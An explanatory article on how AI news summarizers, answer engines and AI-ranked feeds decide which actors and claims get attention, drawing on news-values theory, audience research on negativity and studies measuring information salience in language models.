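# How AI news summarizers decide which actors and claims get attention

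## What do AI news summarizers do, and how can attention be measured?

AI news summarizers are programs that condense news using a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. Some shorten a single article. Others search the web to answer questions about current events, or write a digest that appears above a group of headlines. The output is far shorter than the reporting it draws on, so it leaves out most of the people and statements in that reporting. An *actor* is any person, party, organisation or government that a news text mentions or quotes. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, usually one that the text attributes to an actor. *Salience* is how prominent an actor or claim is in a text.

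Search engines and social media feeds have long influenced which stories reach a reader, but they mostly leave the text unchanged. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* that language models also rewrite the story before anyone reads it. Their paper is an *audit*, a study that gives a deployed system many prepared inputs and measures its outputs.

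### Three kinds of product

A *summarizer*, in the narrow sense, shortens one or more texts that somebody has already picked. The browsers that Xia and colleagues audited do this. A reader who opens an article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge or Perplexity's Comet can ask the built-in AI for a summary without leaving the page. Some publishers put AI-written bullet points above their own articles, and some phones shorten a news alert to a one-line notification.

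An *answer engine* takes a question, searches for web pages, selects some to read (a step that engineers call *retrieval*) and writes an answer, usually with links. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity can do this, as can Google's AI Overviews, the block of generated text above ordinary search results. According to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's yearly Digital News Report, Google switches Overviews off for certain news queries, especially on breaking stories, and shows a row of original articles instead. In the chapter's British example, a search for the latest on the Iran war brought up articles, while a search for background brought up an AI answer.

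An AI-ranked feed predicts what each reader will want and orders stories accordingly, without the reader having to ask a question or choose an article. Google Discover, the stream of suggested stories on many phones, is a large example, and during 2026 it began to do some of what the other two products do. In June, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* that Google appeared to be grouping publishers with related stories under one prominent AI summary. By September, Google was testing a button called "Dive deeper", which Sharma (2026) described in *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less*. The button opens an AI overview of the topic, whereas a tap would normally open the publisher's page. The overview includes links to related stories and original reporting. Google News also has AI features, including story previews and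 audio briefings, and Schwartz (2026) notes in *Google News GAI Features* that Google licenses publishers' content to power them.

### How many people get news this way

According to the Reuters Institute chapter, 10% of people worldwide deliberately use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source of news. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reported from the same data that use was not rising in the UK and the US.

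A separate American survey did find a rise, from 9% in 2025 to 15% in August 2026 (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). The 15% is above the worldwide 10%, probably in large part because the surveys asked different questions. The Digital News Report counts use in a given week, while Haner's figure includes everyone who gets news from chatbots "sometimes" or "often". In Haner's survey, 65% said they never do.

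Far more people come across AI summaries than look for them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarizes the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, a survey in nine countries. It found that 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine in the past week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults now come across AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. When the Pew Research Center asked in February 2026 whether people read the summaries they see, 60% said they do.

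None of these search figures separates news summaries from summaries on other topics, such as recipes. Seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*), so the overlap between AI search summaries and news is probably large. Still, the 57% is best read as an upper limit on the share of people who see AI-written news in search in a given week.

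People who get news from chatbots often don't read what a summary leaves out. Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. About 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, so fewer than half of those users regularly click through. The Reuters Institute acknowledges that people don't remember their own clicking reliably. The true figure would be even lower if respondents overstated their clicking to look diligent.

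### How a language model writes a summary

The summarizer first combines an instruction, such as "summarise this article in five sentences", with the article or with the pages that an answer engine has retrieved. Software splits this input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole summary is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the input and the tokens before it.

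This procedure has no separate stage at which the system must list the actors in an article and score their importance. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may include such a list, but they generate it token by token too. The opening of a summary therefore affects what follows. For example, opening with a politician's name makes another sentence about that politician more likely.

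The probabilities come from training. In the first and longest phase, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of human writing. That writing includes many news reports, which tend to put what the journalist judged most newsworthy in the headline and first paragraph. Scholars call the criteria for this judgment *news values*. The training text also includes abstracts, digests and other texts whose writers chose what to keep. A model that predicts such texts well has learned patterns in what their writers kept, including any preference for conflict or famous names.

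Human ratings come in afterwards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an influential paper from 2020, set out a method that developers have since adapted for general-purpose assistants. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) began with a model that its researchers had already trained on summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit, and then repeated three steps:

1. For each post, the researchers gathered summaries from several sources, including the current model and the human-written originals, and sent them in pairs to evaluators, who picked the better one.
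2. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every summary a score, and the difference between two scores stands for the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. A lead of one point corresponds to about a 73% chance of winning the comparison.
3. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to shift the summarizing model towards outputs with higher scores.

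The evaluators compared whole summaries, and their choices didn't record why they preferred one, such as whether it named the right person or was more fun to read. If evaluators even slightly prefer livelier summaries, the reward model can learn that preference, and the summarizer can learn it from the reward model. Careful instructions to evaluators could counteract this. Training on these comparisons could therefore make a summarizer favor provocative content, but we would have to measure actual summaries to find out whether it has.

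### Four decisions about one council meeting

An invented example makes it easier to see where attention is allocated. A city council passes next year's budget by seven votes to four. During the vote, Councillor Hale calls Councillor Ortiz "a parasite". Ten local outlets each publish one article of the same length, six about the insult and four about the budget. The budget articles quote Councillor Moss, who warns that shorter library hours will hurt poorer districts, and the city treasurer, Lind, who says the cuts will close a deficit.

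In a feed, ranking software determines whether a report of the council meeting reaches the reader, and it may rank a football result higher.

Attention also depends on which articles the system reads. Suppose an answer engine reads three of the ten, picked at random. Of the 120 possible trios, 20 contain only insult articles, so the engine would read none of the budget reporting one time in six. It would miss all the insult articles only one time in thirty. Real engines do not pick at random, but the example shows how much the selection of articles can affect attention before the model starts writing.

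From whatever it has read, the model includes some actors and claims and omits the rest. Lind's explanation may go while Hale's insult stays.

Wording also affects who gets attention. "Hale called Ortiz a parasite", "a councillor insulted a colleague" and "tempers flared during the vote" can all describe the same ten seconds. The last mentions neither Hale nor the insult, so it assigns Hale no blame. Choices like these are part of *framing*, the selection and wording of facts so that one interpretation of an event stands out.

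The products differ in how many of these decisions they make. A feed that groups articles under an AI summary makes all four. With an answer engine, the user's question largely determines the story. A browser button controls only inclusion and wording, because the reader has already picked the article. If Edge condenses one of the six insult articles and the result is entirely about the insult, that focus comes from the outlet's article and the reader's choice of it, so an audit would be wrong to blame the summarizer.

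### Measuring salience

Most audits have measured accuracy, and their main results can seem hard to reconcile. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters, journalists graded more than 3,000 answers from four answer engines. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant issue, and a third had serious sourcing problems. Xia and colleagues studied 41,331 browser summaries of 13,777 American articles and found that, on average, the source article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences.

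The difference comes partly from the task, since an answer engine has to find its own sources and a browser button does not, and partly from the unit of counting. The 90 summaries that Xia and colleagues examined by hand had about ten sentences each, so if 82.8% of sentences are supported, a typical summary would have one or two unsupported sentences, many of them loose paraphrases or added background. The same tools look much worse when the count is by summary instead of by sentence.

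Accuracy is separate from attention, because a summary of the council meeting could be entirely correct without mentioning the budget.

Five simple measures capture much of how a summarizer distributes attention. *Inclusion* records whether an actor or claim appears at all. *Position* is where it first appears. *Share of sentences* is the fraction of the summary's sentences that are about it. *Attribution by name* is the fraction of reported statements that the summary attributes to a named speaker, rather than to "one councillor" or nobody. *Citation*, which applies mainly to answer engines, is the fraction of links that go to a given outlet or to articles on a given subject.

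Suppose an answer engine reads all ten articles and writes this:

> Councillor Hale called Councillor Ortiz a parasite at Tuesday's council meeting. Ortiz demanded an apology. Hale refused. The council passed next year's budget by seven votes to four. Library hours will fall, which one councillor said would hurt poorer districts.

It attaches four links, three to insult articles and one to a budget article. The measures come out as follows.

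| Measure | Insult | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten articles | 60% | 40% |
| Inclusion of actors | Hale and Ortiz (2 of 2) | Moss, but not Lind (1 of 2) |
| Position | Sentence 1 | Sentence 4 |
| Share of sentences | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Attribution by name | 3 of 3 statements | 0 of 1 |
| Citation | 3 of 4 links (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

The summary divides its sentences in exactly the same proportions as the coverage, but it gives the quarrel more prominence through position, naming and links. It puts the insult first and names both parties to it, but refers to Moss, who spoke about libraries, only as "one councillor".

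The insult's share of the summary depends on the unit counted. Two of the three insult sentences are short, so the insult takes up only 17 of the summary's 40 words, or 42.5%. Xia and colleagues had a language model break each summary into self-contained sentences before checking them for accuracy, and the same step would help here. It would split the last sentence in two (library hours will fall; a councillor said this would hurt poorer districts), making the insult three of six statements. The same text can thus yield 60% by sentence, 50% by statement or 42.5% by word, and an auditor who chooses the unit after seeing the results can pick the figure that best supports a preferred conclusion.

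Length also affects what a summary includes. A ten-word version of this summary would have room for the insult or the budget, but hardly for both. For this reason, *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the information a model keeps as its summaries get shorter as a sign of what it ranks highest.

To compare a summary with its sources, one can divide an item's share of the summary by its share of the input. For the insult, this ratio is 1.0 by sentences, about 0.7 by words and 1.25 by links. A ratio above 1 means the item takes up a larger share of the summary than of the coverage. *Amplification*, in the sense of giving a message a larger audience than it would otherwise have had, also depends on readership. A proportional summary still amplifies Hale if it reaches a million people who would never have read a local paper.

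The ratio also uses the ten articles as its baseline, and newsrooms chose the six-to-four split among them. A summarizer that scores exactly 1.0 reproduces that choice. Someone who thinks a city's budget matters more than an insult would want the insult to score well below 1.

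## How do journalists decide what is news, and why does provocation pay?

In the council example, ten newsrooms covered the same meeting, and six wrote about the insult without being told to. Media scholars have studied for decades why newsrooms that work separately make such similar choices, and many start from a Norwegian paper about foreign news.

### Twelve factors

Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, compared the world to an enormous number of radio stations that all broadcast at once, and the journalist to a listener turning the dial. From this comparison they derived eight factors that should make the listener stop at a signal, whatever the culture. They then added four (the last four below) that they thought mattered at least in the north-western part of the world. On their account, an event is more likely to become news if it

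1. happens fast enough to make a complete story between one edition and the next (*frequency*);
2. is large or violent, or suddenly becomes more so (*threshold*);
3. has one clear meaning (*unambiguity*);
4. comes from a familiar culture or has consequences for the reader (*meaningfulness*);
5. matches what people expect or want to happen (*consonance*);
6. is unexpected or rare, while still familiar enough to make sense (*unexpectedness*);
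7. concerns something already in the news (*continuity*);
8. balances the other items on the page or in the bulletin (*composition*);
9. involves an elite nation;
10. involves elite people;
11. makes sense as the work of particular individuals (*personification*);
12. has bad consequences (*negativity*).

Negative events also fit several of the other news factors. Bringing up a child or building a house takes years, but an accident or a fire can destroy either within one news cycle. People also tend to agree that a disaster is bad, but may argue about whether a reform is good. In a society that takes progress for granted, setbacks are more surprising.

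Galtung and Ruge suggested giving an event one point for each of twelve factors it satisfied and treating the total as its newsworthiness. Few events would score twelve. If an event needed six points to become news, there would be 924 different ways to reach exactly six, which they thought helped to explain why the public doesn't notice the factors at work. Under this scoring, an event that scores low on one factor has to make up for it on another, which they called the *complementarity hypothesis*. It implies, for example, that the lower a person's rank, the more unexpected the news about them has to be and the more negative their actions have to be.

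This explains much of why provocation attracts coverage. A prime minister can make the news with an ordinary day's work, but a city councillor needs something more, and an insult is an easy way to provide it. An insult takes seconds, is easy to understand, has a named culprit and victim, and is both negative and unexpected. The budget affects far more people, but its effects will take a year to appear and people will disagree about them. Galtung and Ruge were thinking of criminals here and didn't discuss people who behave badly to get coverage, but their reasoning applies to such people too.

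They also predicted that the factors would operate at every link in the chain from event to reader, with each link selecting what is newsworthy and then exaggerating whatever made it so. The chain was already long in the early 1960s. They examined 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and found that foreign press agencies had supplied about 95% of the news items. An AI system that summarizes newspaper articles adds another link.

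The cuttings supported some of the predictions. One was that news from a distant country would need a more important person to get into the paper, and the Norwegian papers did mention top leaders more often on the Congolese side (47%) than on the Belgian side (15%). But the study covered only three crises, and the researchers had no independent record of events to compare with the coverage. They wrote that their article "hypothesizes rather than demonstrates" the presence of the factors, a caution that many later citations leave out.

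### Testing the list on British newspapers

Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, looked for the twelve factors in 1,276 lead stories from three British newspapers, the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph*. The most common factors were unambiguity (589 stories) and elite people (588). Negativity appeared in 454 stories (36%) and unexpectedness in 276 (22%).

The exercise exposed problems with the list. Many stories weren't about events. "Elite people" put the Spice Girls in the same category as the President of the United States. The papers also wrote unambiguously about highly ambiguous matters, such as NATO's bombing of Serbia, so a finished article may not show whether a factor was present in the event or came from the journalist. This is a problem for all research that infers news values from published stories. Harcup and O'Neill proposed ten news values of their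 own and later tested them on 711 lead stories from ten British papers in November 2014. *What is news?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2016) found bad news in 442 of these stories (62%), surprise in 345 (49%), entertainment in 332 (47%), the power elite in 216 (30%) and good news in 137 (19%).

The two studies support the conclusion that bad news is common in prominent positions. In 2014 it outnumbered good news by about three to one. The rise from 36% to 62% does not show that news had become gloomier, because the later study covered more newspapers, looked mainly at front and right-hand pages, and defined the category differently.

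The later study produced a revised list of fifteen news values. Conflict now has its own entry, after critics objected to treating it as a kind of bad news.

| Preference | 1965 list | 2001 list | 2016 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elites | Elite nations, elite people | Power elite, celebrity | Power elite (now including corporations), celebrity |
| Conflict | No separate entry | Part of bad news | Conflict |
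| Surprise | Unexpectedness | Surprise | Surprise |
| Bad news | Negativity | Bad news | Bad news |

Another addition is *shareability*, meaning that journalists expect people to pass a story on. Harcup and O'Neill found it hard to define and borrowed a former *Guardian* website editor's description, "stuff that makes you laugh and stuff that makes you angry". They also looked at 25 of the most-shared news stories on Facebook and Twitter in 2014. Fourteen contained bad news, a similar proportion to that in the newspapers, but only three involved the power elite. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that readers may have journalists' taste for bad news without their interest in officials.

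Outlets with opposing politics may also share news values. In *NewsHomepages*, Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025) collected snapshots of more than 3,000 news sites' homepages, where editors signal importance through position and size. For each of 31 outlets, they trained a small model to predict which of two neighboring articles the editors would favor, then used one outlet's model to rank another's articles. The right-wing Breitbart and the left-wing *Mother Jones* had some of the most similar preferences, although they cover different topics. But this is weak evidence, because only about one in seven of the Breitbart model's positive predictions about Breitbart's own pages was correct.

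### Gatekeepers and officials

News values describe what journalists look for, and *gatekeeping* theory covers everything else that determines whether an item is published. In a 1950 study, David Manning White asked the wire editor of a small American newspaper to write down why he rejected each story. The editor used about a tenth of the stories he received, rejecting some for openly personal reasons and many for lack of space.

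Pamela Shoemaker turned this idea into a general theory. In *Gatekeeping Theory* (2009), she and Tim Vos describe five levels at which forces act on a story: the individual journalist, the routines of the job, the organization, outside institutions such as advertisers and governments, and the wider society. A force can change direction at the gate. For example, the high cost of an investigation makes a newsroom reluctant to start it, but once the newsroom has paid, the cost becomes a reason to put the story on the front page.

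Provocation also has an advantage because it costs little to report. Reviewing earlier research, Harcup and O'Neill describe a set of commercial news values under which sensational stories are most likely to run, expensive stories are less likely to, and material that arrives ready to print is more likely to. An insult at a public meeting is sensational, ready to print, and costs almost nothing to report, while finding out how shorter library hours would affect poorer districts might take a reporter a week.

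The political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed the *indexing hypothesis* in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990). Bennett argued that journalists adjust the range of views in their coverage to the range in mainstream government debate. The news therefore carries both sides when senior politicians disagree, but few opposing views when they agree, however many citizens hold those views. Bennett's main case was the *New York Times*'s coverage of American aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. Once opposition in Congress weakened, opposing views became scarcer in the paper too, although polls still showed that most Americans were against the aid.

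Indexing has a reasonable defense, since officials can act on their opinions and most other people can't. But it makes the news depend on which arguments politicians choose to have. If all eleven members of the council supported shorter library hours, indexing predicts that readers would hear little from the people who use the libraries. Those people would then need another way to get coverage, and a noisy disruption of the meeting would be more likely to work than a well-argued letter. When a politician who already has standing makes a provocative statement, it can bring a view that reporters used to treat as unacceptable into the official debate, so they feel obliged to cover it.

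### What the professional codes ask

Galtung and Ruge ended by recommending efforts to counteract all twelve factors. They wanted more background, more coverage of ordinary people and distant countries, and more reporting of gradual or positive developments. Professional codes contain some of the same recommendations in more general terms.

The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, adopted the current version of its code of ethics in 2014. The code has four main principles: seek truth and report it, minimize harm, act independently, and be accountable and transparent. Under the first, journalists should "give voice to the voiceless" and look for sources the public seldom hears. They should also provide context and take special care not to misrepresent or oversimplify when "promoting, previewing or summarizing a story". Under the second, they should balance the public's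 need for information against potential harm or discomfort, and avoid "pandering to lurid curiosity", even if others do it. The code is voluntary, and the society cannot enforce it.

The BBC, Britain's largest public broadcaster, addresses proportion more explicitly. Its 2019 Editorial Guidelines require "due impartiality", which involves giving views "due weight" rather than equal time. A minority view need not receive as much space as the prevailing consensus. But the BBC must also reflect a wide range of opinion across its output over time, so that it doesn't knowingly leave out any significant strand of thought.

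These provisions would help the editor of a council report but wouldn't settle what to include. The editor could cite the provision on giving voice to the voiceless as a reason to feature Moss's warning about the libraries, and the clause on lurid curiosity as a reason not to lead with "parasite". But the editor could also cite the American code's provision on holding the powerful accountable as a reason to report how Hale treats colleagues. Neither document contains a general rule of *strategic silence*, which means deliberately not reporting something because coverage would do harm.

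### What people click and share

The best evidence that readers reward negative wording comes from Upworthy, an American site that became famous for its headlines. Its editors wrote up to 25 headlines for a story and showed the most promising ones to different visitors at random. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analyzed the results in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023). They registered their hypotheses before they received the main data, which makes it harder to search for a pattern afterwards. After filtering, they had 12,448 experiments with 53,699 headlines, which visitors saw about 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times.

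The researchers used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words and compared different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. At the average click rate of 1.39%, one more negative word would take a typical headline from about 139 clicks per 10,000 views to about 142.

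A difference of three clicks in 10,000 is small, but such differences add up over thousands of stories if a site always keeps the winning headline. Other differences in wording can matter far more. In one experiment, two headlines for the same story drew click rates of 0.92% and 0.21%. The effect of negative words was strongest for stories about government and the economy, and it appeared even on a site that presented itself as a source of positive news.

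According to Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy archive, about 22% of its tests may not have been properly randomized. This was probably because a web cache showed everybody one headline for a while before moving on to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

Robertson and colleagues predicted that words linked to anger, fear and sadness would all attract clicks, but only sadness did. Fear and moral language reduced clicks, and anger had no clear effect. In an exploratory analysis, some combinations of emotions, including outrage, were associated with more clicks, but that result needs confirming on new data. *Provocation* is a statement or act designed to draw attention by causing anger, fear or shock. The Upworthy results show that negative wording attracts readers, but they don't show that provocation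 does.

Sharing may work differently from clicking because other people can see it. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) found that in tweets on contentious political topics, each word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* gives the usual explanation, that moral language signals which group a person belongs to and emotion motivates people to pass the message on. A 2025 replication and meta-analysis by Brady and colleagues found a smaller increase of 13% per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 20%). The effect multiplies, so three such words would be associated with about 44% more retweets.

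Unlike the Upworthy tests, these studies are observational. Nobody assigned the words at random, and people who use heated language may differ from other users in many ways. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn argued that the usual statistical tests are poorly suited to such noisy data. They built a deliberately absurd rival theory, that the letters X, Y and Z make a message spread, and found that the moral-emotional model did no better. The later meta-analysis makes it less likely that the original correlation was a fluke of one dataset, but it doesn't show that moral-emotional words cause messages to spread.

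How emotional language affects sharing also depends on the subject. In tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer killed Michael Brown, *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* reports that negative language predicted retweets and positive language didn't. For tweets about COVID-19 research, *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words had no clear effect. People seem to reward outrage more in political arguments than in discussions of medical papers.

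Editors respond to these signals, at least to some extent. Harcup and O'Neill cite a study that found audience clicks affected the choice of news at the five largest Dutch newspapers. They also cite a survey of more than 300 American editors that supported the same conclusion.

### Coverage won by provocation

Donald Trump's first presidential campaign is the standard example of a politician gaining coverage through provocation. In *Pre-Primary News Coverage of the 2016 Presidential Race* (2016), Thomas Patterson of Harvard examined how eight major American news outlets covered the candidates during 2015, and estimated that Trump's coverage was worth about $55 million in advertising, more than any Republican rival's. His coverage began to climb when he was still low in the polls and had raised hardly any money, so the usual reasons for covering a candidate heavily did not yet apply. Patterson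 concluded that journalists were responding to a story that was new, unusual and sensational.

Much of this early coverage was favorable, because reports of growing crowds and rising poll numbers make a candidate look successful. Coverage turned sharply negative in the general election. In a second report, *News Coverage of the 2016 General Election* (2016), Patterson found that about 42% of coverage concerned who was winning and about 10% concerned policy.

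It's difficult to say how much of the attention Trump earned by being provocative, because he was also a television celebrity and an unlikely candidate, and fame and surprise are both news values. Once he led the polls, editors also had an ordinary reason to cover his campaign heavily. The case does show that a candidate can receive exceptional coverage before having exceptional support.

Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) studied television on a much larger scale in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*. They divided 408,464 news episodes, broadcast by six American stations between January 2013 and March 2025, into about 3.5 million segments. They then used language models to label, among other things, whether each segment criticized a party's views, reinforced them or used inflammatory language. The results for the three cable stations were as follows.

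| Share of segments that | Fox News | MSNBC | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticize the opposing party's views | 61.6% | 52.5% | 35.0% |
| Reinforce the favored party's views | 69.8% | 39.3% | 22.7% |
| Use inflammatory or derogatory language | 33.6% | 18.1% | 10.5% |
| Focus on factual reporting | 16.6% | 32.9% | 49.4% |

The ratio of attacks on opponents to support for its own side is a poor measure of how provocative a station is. MSNBC and CNN, which lean towards the Democrats, attacked Republican views more often than they supported Democratic ones. Fox News, which favors the Republicans, did the reverse, yet it attacked its opponents in a larger share of segments than either rival and used inflammatory language most often. CNN had the highest ratio of attack to support but used the least inflammatory language.

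The labels seem fairly solid. Four other language models with different political leanings produced the same main patterns, and the partisanship scores agreed well with those of human coders. But the labels don't distinguish fair criticism from unfair, and Dutta and colleagues measured what the stations broadcast, not whether attacks brought in more viewers. MSNBC and CNN became more negative about Republicans when a Republican was president, which could reflect a partisan audience, closer scrutiny of the government, or both. The three traditional broadcasters, ABC, CBS and NBC, stayed close to neutral throughout.

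### When the conflict is the news

An editor could reply that conflict is often important in itself. Strikes, insurrections and wars count as conflict on the 2016 list, and no serious newspaper could leave them out. Galtung and Ruge found it unsurprising that elites get attention, because what powerful people do usually has larger consequences. If a leading candidate threatens to jail opponents, voters need to know, even if the candidate made the threat to get headlines. Even Hale's insult might deserve its six articles if it was part of a campaign of abuse that was driving people off the council.

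This reply is correct about many stories, so heavy coverage of a provocateur doesn't prove that the incentive for attention has distorted the news. Showing distortion requires a comparison in which importance stays the same while something else changes. The Upworthy experiments come closest. Every headline in a test led to the same story, so the importance of the event can't explain why the more negative version attracted more clicks. But those experiments measured what readers clicked on, and editors can ignore what readers prefer.

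Patterson's timing evidence is directly about editors, but it comes from one very unusual campaign. The content of coverage offers another check. If a provocative proposal deserves attention because of what it would do, reports should spend much of their space on its effects. Policy's 10% share of coverage in 2016 suggests that they often didn't. A reporter covering the council meeting who thinks the insult matters can give it a sentence and then explain what Hale and Ortiz disagreed about.

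## How does a language model judge what matters?

Galtung and Ruge expected news to be selected again at every step between event and reader, and AI summarization is now one of those steps. A model has no written list of news values unless somebody puts one in its instructions, so researchers have to infer its priorities from its output, much as Harcup and O'Neill inferred editors' priorities from published stories. Unlike researchers who study newspapers, they can also give a model the same text again and ask for a shorter summary.

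### Shrinking the summary

In the experiments in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, models summarized each document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and the researchers treated whatever survived in the shortest version as most salient. They tracked what survived in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read summaries of different lengths and wrote questions that most documents of that type would answer, such as which condition a medical trial treated.
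2. Software grouped questions that asked for the same thing. The researchers merged overlapping groups by hand and kept one question from each.
3. A smaller model answered each question from the full document, then split the answer into single claims.
4. Another model checked which of those claims each summary supported.

The resulting score is called *answerability*. For a question *t* and a summary *s*, it is

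f(t, s) = (1 / |A|) × Σ e(a, s)

where A is the set of claims in the full answer, |A| is the number of those claims, and e(a, s) is 1 if the summary supports claim *a* and 0 if it doesn't. In other words, it is the share of the answer's claims that the summary supports. A table of these scores, with a row for each question and a column for each length, is a *content salience map*. Averaging the maps of many documents gives a map for a whole type of text.

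For example, we can treat the ten articles on the council meeting as one document. The answer to "What happened between Hale and Ortiz?" contains three claims: Hale called Ortiz a parasite, Ortiz demanded an apology, and Hale refused. The answer to "What did the council decide about the budget, and what will follow?" contains five: the budget passed, the vote was seven to four, library hours will fall, Moss warned that this would hurt poorer districts, and Lind said the cuts would close a deficit.

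Suppose a model writes this in 10 words:

> Councillor Hale calls Councillor Ortiz a parasite during budget vote.

And this in 20:

> Councillor Hale called Councillor Ortiz a parasite on Tuesday as the council passed next year's budget by seven to four.

With the 40-word summary from the earlier example as the longest version, the map looks like this.

| Question | 10 words | 20 words | 40 words |
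|---|---|---|---|
| Hale and Ortiz | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| The budget | 0/5 = 0.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The 10-word summary keeps only the quarrel. A model that weighted the topics differently might have produced "Council passes budget seven to four, cutting library opening hours", which is also 10 words and scores 0.60 on the budget and zero on the quarrel.

The example also shows some weaknesses in the score. Every claim counts equally, so at 20 words the budget scores higher than the quarrel, although the summary opens with the insult. The score also depends on how the claims are worded. The 40-word summary attributes the warning about libraries to "one councillor", so it doesn't support the claim that *Moss* gave the warning. If the full answer had said "a councillor warned", the budget would score 0.80 instead of 0.60.

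A third, less obvious weakness is that the questions come from summaries that models wrote, so a subject that every summary omits may never become a question. If no summary mentioned the deficit and no broader question covered it, the map would have no row to show that it was missing. The method is therefore better at ranking subjects that models sometimes include than at finding those they always omit.

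### What 13 models kept

The researchers tested 13 models on four types of text. They deliberately chose unusual summarizing tasks, for which training data probably contains few human-written examples to imitate.

| Text | Documents | Average length (words) | Questions | Correlation between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of medical trials | 200 | 290 | 21 | 0.46 |
| "Related work" sections of language-technology papers | 185 | 459 | 14 | 0.26 |
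| Discussion sections of astrophysics papers | 106 | 703 | 13 | 0.16 |
| Meeting transcripts | 90 | 10,837 | 10 | 0.60 |

None of these texts are news. The closest are the political transcripts, which make up a third of the meeting transcripts. This matters because training data contains far more human-written summaries of news than of these kinds of text. The models are also old. The newest is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, several generations behind the systems people use at the end of 2026.

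The models had a clear order of priorities. In the medical abstracts, the focus of the study and the condition treated scored well even in 10-word summaries, while the study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts mentioned them fairly consistently, so a rare topic could still be included. This result is about topics that are rare across a type of text, and we can't infer from it what a model does when six of the ten articles it is summarizing repeat the same insult.

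The choices were also fairly stable. Each model wrote five summaries of every document at every length, and the researchers checked whether the same claims turned up each time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the models scored about 0.80 on the medical abstracts and about 0.75 on the other texts. Agreement fell slightly as summaries got longer, perhaps because most documents contain many details of middling importance that could fill the extra space. If news works the same way, someone who asks for the same summary twice will usually get the same main points, and chance will mostly affect whether secondary figures such as Moss and Lind appear.

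Models from one family did not consistently agree with each other more than with models from other companies. Newer and larger models also tended to make choices more like those of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. A reader who compares two assistants' summaries may therefore get less of a second opinion than they expect.

### Stated and actual priorities

The researchers also tried the much easier method of asking each model what it considers important. Each model rated the importance of every question from 1 to 5, five times, with the questions in a different order each time. These ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with what the same model's summaries kept, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.56, and lowest for an open model called OLMo, at 0.12.

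One reason is that the ratings were unstable. A model's repeated ratings had an average correlation of 0.45 with each other, compared with 0.98 for the priorities that the researchers inferred from its summaries. But summaries built from randomly chosen text reached 0.92, because almost any procedure looks steady when its scores are averaged over a hundred or so documents. The claim-by-claim figures of 0.75 to 0.80 are a better guide to how consistent the models were.

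The researchers also asked 18 experts, including physicians for the medical trials, to rate the same questions. The models' actual priorities had an average correlation of 0.24 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.22 for the random summaries.

The test behind this poor result was not very precise. The last column of the table shows that the experts often disagreed among themselves, so no model could match all of them. They rated each question in general, after seeing one example answer, and might have chosen differently when writing a summary. The comparison also used the 200-word summaries, which didn't have to leave out much of a 290-word abstract. But the researchers picked that length because it matched the experts best, so the shorter summaries, which involve harder choices, matched them less well on average.

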